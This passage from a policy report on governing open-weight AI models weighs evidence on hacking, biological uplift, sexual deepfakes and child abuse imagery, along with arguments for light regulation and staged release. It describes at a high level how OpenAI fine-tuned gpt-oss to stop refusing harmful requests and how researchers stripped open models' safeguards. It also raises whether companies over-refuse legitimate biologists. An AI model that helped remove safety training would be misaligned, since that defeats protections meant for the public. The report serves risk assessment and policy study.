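It is much weaker evidence about smaller attacks. The developer of a closed model can report the hacking it catches, but nobody keeps such records for a downloaded copy. Investigators find the malware and the commands, but can seldom tell whether a person, a closed model or an open model wrote them. Public reports will therefore tend to undercount attacks with open models. Five or six weeks is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to discover they have been robbed.

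In late October software makers disclosed so many critical flaws, in GitLab and other widely used products, that people began to speak of "Black October". By 30 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had also paused withdrawals, and people suspected hackers of stealing billions. That day Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by what he had written but said he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He noted that the chaos had so far been confined to those running large digital products.

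Black October weakens Lambert's remark that little had changed, but it doesn't refute the original objection. A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and many of the disclosures came from people trying to get the flaws fixed. Lambert himself says that thieves robbed cryptocurrency exchanges long before AI could help them. The events also don't show which models, if any, the hackers used.

There is some evidence that attackers use open tools. 日本時事新聞 mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model in a cloud system they had taken over. This lets attackers use the expensive chips that a large model needs without paying for them or dealing with a hosting company that might notice what they are doing. Axios reports that hackers used open-source AI agents in an attack on Taiwan's government. However, such an agent is a program that directs a model, and that model can be closed.

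## Biological misuse and sexual deepfakes

A biological attack carried out with a model's help could kill a very large number of people, but there is no public record of one, so regulators have to base their decisions on tests before any harm has occurred. Sexual deepfakes, meaning fake sexual images of real people, harm one person at a time, and downloadable models have made them easy to make and common. Their harm is well documented, but it is hard to find anyone with both the power and a reason to stop it.

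### How researchers measure uplift

In biosecurity, uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what they could do with the internet, books and other existing tools. For example, a model that repeats what is in a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

The least expensive way to test a model for uplift is to give it an exam. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that works on biological risks, uses four sets of questions, which cover routine molecular biology, practical virology, work with especially dangerous viruses, and knowledge that only a few leading experts have. Most questions list at least four statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every correct one and no others. Random guessing on four statements would succeed about once in 16 tries, so a score of 50% is far above chance.

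These exams test the model alone, so they don't directly measure uplift, which is how much a model helps people. Researchers therefore also run trials in which some people work with a model and others work without one. Trials are slower and more expensive than exams, and few have taken place in a laboratory.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could, because anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this "malicious fine-tuning". The imagined attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train such a model from scratch.

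OpenAI first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. It then trained the model further on biology, with access to a web browser. For comparison, it tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest open model, but mostly by small margins. On SecureBio's exams, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. Similar training in hacking barely improved it.

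OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It had rated o3 below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell below "High", and OpenAI released the weights.

The comparison probably overstates what the release added, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same training. It may also understate what an attacker could do, since OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools. The company was also judging a product it wanted to publish. Even so, this was a much better test than counting refusals, because it examined the kind of model an attacker would use.

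The result of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also applied only to the models of August 2025. The paper warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

### Newer open-weight models

Open models have since become much better at these exams. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares Beam with 12 other open models. The table adds SecureBio's April results for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5.

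| Exam | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | not comparable |
| Dangerous human viruses | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough because SecureBio has updated some of its questions, but the one with experts is clearer. Even the weakest of the 13 open models scored 48.3% on the exam about dangerous viruses, compared with the expert reference of 31%.

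*BioTIER* (2026) reports that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic also takes precautions with Claude Opus 4.8 because of evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. If exam scores are a good guide to danger, people can already download much of the knowledge these companies are guarding. Otherwise, the companies may be refusing legitimate biologists for little benefit.

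Open models also differ in how often they refuse high-risk biology requests. Beam refused 64.6% of one set of these requests and Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, while ten of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that researchers have already used fine-tuning to strip an open model's safeguards and recover hazardous information. Reflection AI's biological assessment of Beam doesn't report any tests with malicious fine-tuning. It rated the risk "Limited" mainly because Beam added little to what other open models offered. Beam probably does add little, but small additions can still accumulate across releases.

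Biological-design models raise a different problem from chatbots because they learn from genetic or protein sequences and can produce new ones. *ViroBench* (2026) tested 66 models trained on genetic sequences. Their understanding was weaker for viruses unlike those in their training data. Statistically likely sequences were not necessarily biologically valid, so a realistic-looking output is weak evidence that a design would work. The variety of species in the training data also mattered more than the model's size, so a rule that covered only large models could miss more capable small ones.

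### From the screen to the laboratory

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without biological training attempted eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those without it and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though they did worse than the models alone.

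The results were very different in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' filters for dangerous requests turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

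So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result doesn't show that AI made no difference. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with no benefit or a moderate one, but it counts against a very large one. Specialists and practised forecasters had overestimated both groups, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other would finish.

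Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between exam results and laboratory results. Experts write exam questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the trial either. Its models date from mid-2025. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. People with a biology degree might also gain more, because they can recognise a bad answer. In an Anthropic test, PhD-level biologists wrote better plans with Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone (0.64 against 0.37 on a scale from zero to one), although no plan was fully workable. There seems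 to be no comparable laboratory trial with experts. SecureBio likewise thought that GPT-5.5 probably helped novices less because it tended to withhold practical detail, but that experienced people might still get useful direction from it.

Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a past pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points.

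The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because no participant worked without a model. At best, it compares the two models. The one high score also matters more than an outlier usually would, because a released model reaches far more than ten people and only one of them has to succeed for an attack to occur.

### Acting before any harm is visible

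Waiting for evidence of harm before regulating, a common rule for new technology, works badly when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to start an epidemic, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing one that kills a million people. They would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If open models multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, that average would rise by 400. But the chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic would fall only from 99.0% to 98.6%, so a regulator waiting for evidence would almost certainly see none in either case.

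The same reasoning can also justify far too much, since it would apply equally to microbiology courses and YouTube. If only ten people want to start an epidemic, and each has a one-in-100-million chance, the same models would add an average of 0.04 deaths a year. Nobody has measured either number, and anyone who wants a ban can assume larger ones. The reasoning also leaves out the people whom open models might save, for example by helping a small laboratory identify an outbreak.

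Tests are valuable because they can change the estimate of risk before a disaster happens. A regulator could announce in advance what result would justify withholding weights, such as novices with the model completing laboratory tasks at several times the rate of novices with only the internet. It would then have to treat a well-run null result as a reason to allow release. Without such a commitment, the regulator can cite a model's alarming exam score as a reason for restriction but ignore a reassuring trial.

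Restrictions can also be narrow. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological design tasks, recommends measures against one particularly dangerous skill in all models and controlled access to two others. It also mentions better screening by companies that make DNA to order. Screening applies no matter which model a customer has used, including models that people have already downloaded.

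### Downloadable deepfake models

The evidence on sexual deepfakes comes from use rather than from tests. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models. Uploaders give this tag to models that imitate a real person. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022.

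Most of these deepfake models are small add-on files that adjust a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, to draw one particular person. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a good consumer graphics card. Hawkins and colleagues also examined 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and found that 96% depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one woman had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

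The study measures how easily people can get these models, not how many sexual images they make with them. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and some downloads were surely harmless. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The study also leaves out models that people share privately.

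People faked sexual images with Photoshop long before these models existed. The models make this faster, remove the need for skill and let users avoid the filters on closed image services.

### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed from the internet, counted 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 40% increase compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

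These figures cover only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026). The number of AI videos had already risen sharply, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026). About 65% of the AI videos from 2025 fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of other videos (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

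Some of the images show real children. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have come from ordinary editing software.

The IWF's totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so they can't show exactly how fast the problem is growing. They don't show how much of the material came from open models either. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says only that the spread of open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos. That is plausible, because people making illegal images have reason to prefer a model that no company can monitor.

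### Who changed Civitai's rules

Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people on its site and let people ask for their likeness to be removed. But the ban on sexual depictions applied to images displayed on the site and did not clearly cover the models that could generate them. An uploader could advertise a model of an actress with a modest portrait, and anyone who downloaded it could then make sexual images of her on their own computer.

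Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues sampled Stable Diffusion and Flux models and found that about 4% of those on Hugging Face were deepfake models, compared with 18% on Civitai. The stricter rule may have helped, although the two sites attract different users and the researchers used different criteria to select models from each. The Hugging Face sample still included almost 200 deepfake models, which suggests that the site mostly waited for complaints.

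Civitai was much stricter about children. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and the Oxford study found no models designed to make them. The site had adopted safety principles from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and said that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for generating abuse images. Civitai could therefore enforce a rule when it chose to, and models for generating images of adult women probably received less attention because they carried less legal risk and many of the site's users wanted them.

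Unlike the users of a faulty program, Civitai's users got what they wanted, and the women depicted in the models had no part in running the site. A woman could ask for a model of her to be removed only if she knew it existed, and someone else could then upload another. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" models, and one had uploaded 975 of them, so banning the most active accounts might have reduced the supply considerably.

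Civitai banned models and images of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, which could cut off its income. Its users had not demanded the ban, and it told them the change was necessary to continue talks with payment providers. But payment companies are an awkward substitute for a regulator, because they answer to nobody for such decisions and could just as easily press a site to remove lawful material.

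The ban also led users to move some of the models elsewhere. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited such models.

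## The case for leaving open release lightly governed

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American ones, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that this had rattled Silicon Valley. On 24 July Nvidia, Meta and 23 other companies and groups replied with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". By 3 August more than 270 organisations, including OpenAI and Google, had signed the letter.

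Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and he agreed with much of the letter. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether a very capable model should have to pass a test before its developer publishes the weights.

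### Who controls the technology

If a handful of companies hold all the best models, they can decide who uses them, for what and at what price, and a government can pressure those companies. Publishing a model's weights weakens this control because any company with enough chips can then sell access to it. Hosts have to compete on price, and a customer refused by one can go to another. Microsoft and the other signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, says that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

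Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, extend the argument to future AI much more capable than today's. They think open release would help maintain a balance of power and so reduce the risk of catastrophe, though they call the whole debate about such systems highly speculative.

Critics reply that releasing weights freely leaves most power with those who already hold it. In 2023 David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that even the most open AI systems do not by themselves ensure democratic access or real competition. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) quotes their reasons, which are that a few corporations own most of the computing power needed to build models and run them at scale, that preparing good training data takes a lot of paid work, and that large firms can also profit from outsiders'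 unpaid improvements. Amodei similarly wrote on X in August 2026 that open weights shift power somewhat towards whoever has the most chips, meaning roughly the leading laboratories and perhaps the hardware makers.

These replies show that open weights are not enough, but open weights can still help. A hospital that can choose between ten hosts is better off than one with a single supplier, even if all ten hosts buy their chips from Nvidia. Open Future, a digital policy organisation, accepts the critics' account of the bottlenecks and still concludes that any alternative to the big companies' AI has to be open. The benefit also depends on model size. Someone who runs a small model on a home computer is almost beyond anyone's control, while most users of the largest models still depend on a host.

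Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, compare large open models, which are free to copy but expensive to run, to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so big that nobody can find anything without a paid guide. Their remedy is "public AI", which treats models as infrastructure, like roads or water, and rests on four principles:

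- Governments should pay for running models, refining them and supplying data, as well as for the initial training.
- Researchers, local communities and others outside the big companies should be able to build, adapt and use competitive models.
- Institutions that answer to the public, such as universities and national laboratories, should host and maintain the models.
- Private companies should make commitments on openness, safety and community control, and governments might require them to.

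Public supercomputers have already trained BLOOM and several European models for languages such as Finnish, Swedish and Norwegian. But Tan and colleagues report that the European projects spread the available computing power so thinly that none had enough to train a frontier model, and newer projects aim to cover many languages at once.

Public AI mostly involves spending, so it is compatible with light rules on release. It also gives some power to whoever controls the budget. A ministry that pays for the computers could favour models that suit the government. Having several independent funders would guard against this, but it would split up the computing power again. Publishing the weights of publicly funded models would help, since a later government could not take them back.

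### Research that needs the weights

Someone with a model's weights can record the calculations inside it while it answers a question, alter them, and see how the answer changes. They can also fine-tune the model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A customer who can only send questions and read the replies can do very little of this. Downloaded weights stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may change or retire a hosted model at any time.

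Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a US Senate committee on 3 December that open models can help researchers "examine and improve AI", including its safety and security (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

A developer could instead let outside researchers work on the weights under its supervision, without publishing them. This would meet much of the need, but researchers now often get much weaker access. Tan and colleagues describe laboratories that let auditors send requests to a hosted model, sometimes with free credits worth $1,000 or more. The laboratory may watch what the auditors do and can end their access, which puts anyone who finds an embarrassing fault in a poor position. Researchers often cannot check which version they are testing, or whether it behaves the same way for ordinary customers.

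Improved supervised access would remove some of this advantage of open release, but until outsiders have it, published weights are more dependable. Still, the research argument supports some releases more than others, since researchers may learn more from a fully documented model such as OLMo than from a stronger one released as weights alone.

Researchers also don't need every new model on the day it is finished. They can develop many methods on an older model and test them later on a newer one. Some results will not carry over, however. For example, someone who wants to know whether GLM-5.3's safeguards can be removed has to test GLM-5.3.

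Microsoft and the other signatories go further and argue that openness lets many people find weaknesses and build safeguards, as it did for open-source software. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop, and he wants testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can show how dangerous a model is but not how much outsiders would have learned from it, so a regulator who relied on tests alone would underestimate the benefit of openness.

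### A model no provider can withdraw

In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's closed models. Kahn reports that the British government then began assessing how losing access to the leading American models would affect the country's productivity and cyber defences. A British company that had built its product on downloaded weights could have carried on as before. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, notes that Anthropic itself made the same argument as the open letter when Washington restricted its model.

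Independence also matters in more ordinary cases. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Hugging Face did the same to keep stolen passwords in-house when it investigated its break-in. A firm that has spent months fine-tuning an open model keeps the result even if the original developer raises its prices or goes out of business. With a hosted model, the provider may change the model's behaviour overnight, and customers whose products relied on the old behaviour have to adapt.

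Running your own model is hard work, however. Tan and colleagues list what a download lacks compared with a hosted service, including regular updates, connections to other tools and guaranteed availability. A hospital without the staff or chips to run a model itself will rent from a host, which may then see its data. With an open model, the hospital can still choose a host under its own country's laws and switch to another if the terms get worse, which a closed model's customer often can't do.

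Independence also covers only the model someone already has. Meta can stop publishing weights or tighten its terms at any time, and Tan and colleagues point out that the Llama licence is explicitly revocable. Such a change may hardly matter to a hospital that uses a model to sort letters, but it matters more to a software company whose competitors will switch to something better within months.

The hardest objection is that if Washington cannot take a model away from a British hospital, the developer cannot take it away from a fraudster either. Eiras and colleagues, who strongly favour open release, count the inability to recall a model or force an update among its drawbacks. Accepting this drawback is plainly worthwhile for a model that sorts hospital letters. For one that can write exploits for a popular browser, it depends on how much the hospital needs that particular model when a less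 capable one might do.

### The cost of rules, and who benefits

Eiras and colleagues want governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development largely alone. They argue that a developer should not be liable when someone else misuses an open model, unless the developer built it to encourage misuse. They fear that tighter regulation would endanger a young field, and note that some leading AI companies have called for it.

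Concern about legal risk is reasonable. A university laboratory that publishes weights can't predict what strangers will do with them, so it can't estimate what liability might cost, and its lawyers may advise against publishing even a harmless model. A company that hosts its model can at least limit its exposure by banning customers who misuse it.

Because the proposal makes the fraudster liable and not the developer, victims bear the loss when the police can't find the fraudster. Exempting developers from liability therefore makes more sense for a speech recogniser than for a model they know is good at hacking.

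Another worry about licensing is what economists call regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule so that it protects them from competitors. If getting a model approved cost an invented figure of $2 million, Anthropic's revenue, which Kahn puts at a rate of $65 billion a year, would cover that in about 16 minutes. A start-up with sales of $10 million a year would need more than ten weeks. Sacks says a licensing agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and that developers would have to wait for approval while their Chinese competitors faced no such delay.

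Amodei's answer is to exempt small developers. His August post cites California's AI safety law SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and says that Anthropic wants stricter tests for the leading models than for those catching up. He also compares fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but defend the weak better than a mob does. Kahn draws a comparison with San Francisco's restaurants, which have to obey food safety rules. Big chains probably comply more easily, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

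An exemption deals with the start-up's $2 million bill, but it doesn't help when a rule requires something that no open developer can do. If a law required every developer to monitor how people use a model and to switch it off in an emergency, Anthropic could comply, but Moonshot couldn't for weights that people had already downloaded. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) expresses roughly this suspicion in the rest of its title, which says the company just wants to "ban everything that makes them good".

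The charge is too strong for Amodei's July proposal, because he wrote that testing should decide whether open models pose a greater risk. But a lot would depend on the pass mark and on what happens when a model fails. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* that Amodei had called in June for governments to be able to block dangerous AI systems. A sensible test would assume that some users will strip an open model's safeguards, so an open model might fail where an equally capable closed one passed. Closed developers would benefit from that result even if the regulator acted for good reasons.

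Most of the people in this argument stand to gain from the policies they prefer. In Nvidia's case, The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) notes that cheaper models could leave more of the industry's revenue for hardware. Nvidia would also lose customers under the ban Amodei wants on selling powerful chips to China.

Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Constantin judged in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed the letter anyway, a few days late. Amodei concedes that banning Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but says this has never been his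 aim.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, runs AI Fund, which starts companies that would benefit from cheap AI models. In *When guardrails go wrong*, he claims that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work now aims to stoke fear to win rules that hinder competitors. Ng is right that closed developers have a motive to stoke fear, but that doesn't show that their findings are false. Government testers with no models to sell also rated GLM-5.3 highly at hacking. Ng also compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend on how people use it. The comparison works for most models, but some could let one person attack thousands of computers, which a hammer can't do.

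Karpf objects to letting the AI industry police itself at all. He directs this criticism at Amodei, but it applies equally to the companies behind the open letter, which want to decide for themselves what to publish.

### If other countries release anyway

Supporters of light governance often add that restraint by one country would be futile. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If American developers stopped publishing weights, companies and researchers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models, which are often cheaper than closed ones.

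How much a national restriction achieves depends on which models it covers. Preventing the release of Amazon's Ergo would have given the public almost no protection, because a criminal could have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Keeping the weights of the leading closed American models private does stop attackers from downloading a model that capable, but only until open models catch up. The argument that restrictions are futile is therefore a good reason not to restrict Ergo, but a poor reason to publish the weights of the best closed models.

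A restriction can also work as written and still do no good. The United States could probably stop American hospitals from using Kimi, since hospitals obey the law. But, as Amodei says of such a ban, the people likely to launch cyberattacks or biological attacks are seldom legitimate American businesses. The ban would therefore deprive hospitals of a useful tool without hindering attackers.

The failure of a restriction also does not make a release desirable. Suppose that two countries both publish models that could help someone make a dangerous virus. Either country would achieve little by stopping alone, but both might be much safer if they stopped together. The futility of stopping alone is a reason to seek an agreement, and it does not settle whether the models should have been published.

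An agreement with China may be difficult but isn't hopeless. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, which counts against the idea that it will never restrain its developers. Amodei thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological weapons made with AI because they would endanger China too. Hedlin expects agreement to be easier if both countries have leading open models, since each would then be giving up something similar. Otherwise, an American proposal to limit open weights would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

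Hedlin wants the American government to pay for safer open models. It would promise a set sum to any American developer whose model met published standards for performance and safety, and would pay only once the model was delivered. He thinks the fund would need tens of billions of dollars. He also wants closed laboratories to consider selling open ones the right to train on their models' answers, which is called distillation.

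Paying developers to meet a safety standard has an advantage over licensing, because a developer that misses the standard loses the payment but can still publish. Payments would do less to stop attackers, since someone planning a crime would choose a Chinese model with weak safeguards over an equally capable American one with strong safeguards. They would mostly benefit ordinary users, who might get a safer model without having to look for one.

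### Where the case is strongest

The argument for light governance is strongest when people can already download an equally capable model. Another model like Ergo then helps hosts compete, gives researchers more to study and gives customers another supplier. Attackers gain very little from it, though such small gains can add up.

The case for light governance is also strong when defenders can quickly fix the weaknesses a model helps attackers exploit. Microsoft and the other signatories say that defenders need models as good as the attackers', which makes sense for software flaws if maintainers have time to fix them. Biology may be different. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the rollout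 of Covid-19 vaccines.

The strength of the case also depends on local circumstances. A British hospital that could lose its American supplier has more to gain from open weights than one with several dependable suppliers. A small model that the hospital can run in its own building gives it more independence than a huge one. The case for leaving releases alone is also stronger where the only alternative is a blanket ban or a licence that a university laboratory could never afford.

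The case for light governance is weakest for the first downloadable model with a dangerous new ability, especially if defences against it take years to build. The open letter's preference for acting on demonstrated harm would then mean waiting until a model that nobody could withdraw had hurt people.

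## Staged release and controlled access

A developer that doesn't know how dangerous a model is can widen access in steps and see what happens after each one. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 was far weaker than any model in dispute today, but its release became a pattern for later ones and drew objections that people still make.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, which it published from smallest to largest in 2019. The version with about 124 million weights came out in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the 1.5 billion version in November. Each wrote somewhat more convincing text than the one before. If people misused one version, OpenAI could withhold the larger ones, but it couldn't take back what it had already published.

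Between releases, OpenAI and several universities studied what the model could do. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small gain in credibility between the last two was a reason to release the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. The company looked for misuse of the smaller versions and found no strong evidence of any.

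Critics thought the caution was misplaced. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the danger and obstructing scientists who wanted to check its work. The AI researcher Hugh Zhang argued that people had learned to distrust photographs because Photoshop was widely available, and would learn to distrust text in the same way. The Brown students' copy appeared in August, so for the last two and a half months OpenAI was withholding its model when people could already get a similar one.

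GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that staging worked. But by November OpenAI had measurements that nobody had in February, and these supported publishing the model.

### Access without the weights

Each stage of GPT-2's release offered a model of a different size. Most developers now widen access to a single model in stages instead, offering it to more people or on looser terms. Toby Shevlane set out the reasoning in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, the developer limits what people can do with a model and prevents them from getting around those limits by modifying or copying it. Shevlane thought an online service suited this best, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. A bank could then use the model to search the bank's own app for flaws, while the developer blocked requests to attack another bank.

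In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, put the options on a scale with six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own programs | GPT-3 |
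| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | Weights, code and data | BLOOM |

The second level is a way of moving between the others. Who qualifies for access at each level also matters. A hosted model for 50 chosen companies is much more restricted than one for anyone with a credit card.

### Four steps and one decision-maker

A present-day staged release that ends in open weights might go like this:

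1. The developer's staff test the model, ideally with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Managers decide whether anyone outside should use it.
2. Chosen partners use the model on the developer's computers. They may find dangers that the staff missed, or use the time to repair their own systems. The developer picks the partners and can cut them off.
3. Ordinary customers get hosted access. The developer sets the rules, watches for misuse and can tighten its filters or withdraw the model.
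4. The developer publishes the weights.

Unless the law requires otherwise, the company that built the model makes all four decisions. Outside testers can advise the company, but it may lose customers by waiting. The fourth step should require the strongest evidence because it is the only one that can't be reversed.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has taken its strongest hacking models through the first three steps and stopped there. It announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on 7 April (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It also reports that Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious, and that Mozilla found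 and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Outsiders can't check most of these totals, because Anthropic withholds the details until users have had time to install the fixes. The figures for open-source software are more informative. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 projects as high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the 1,752 are typical, the full set contains nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

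Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, or 6%, according to the company's count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also disputed the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

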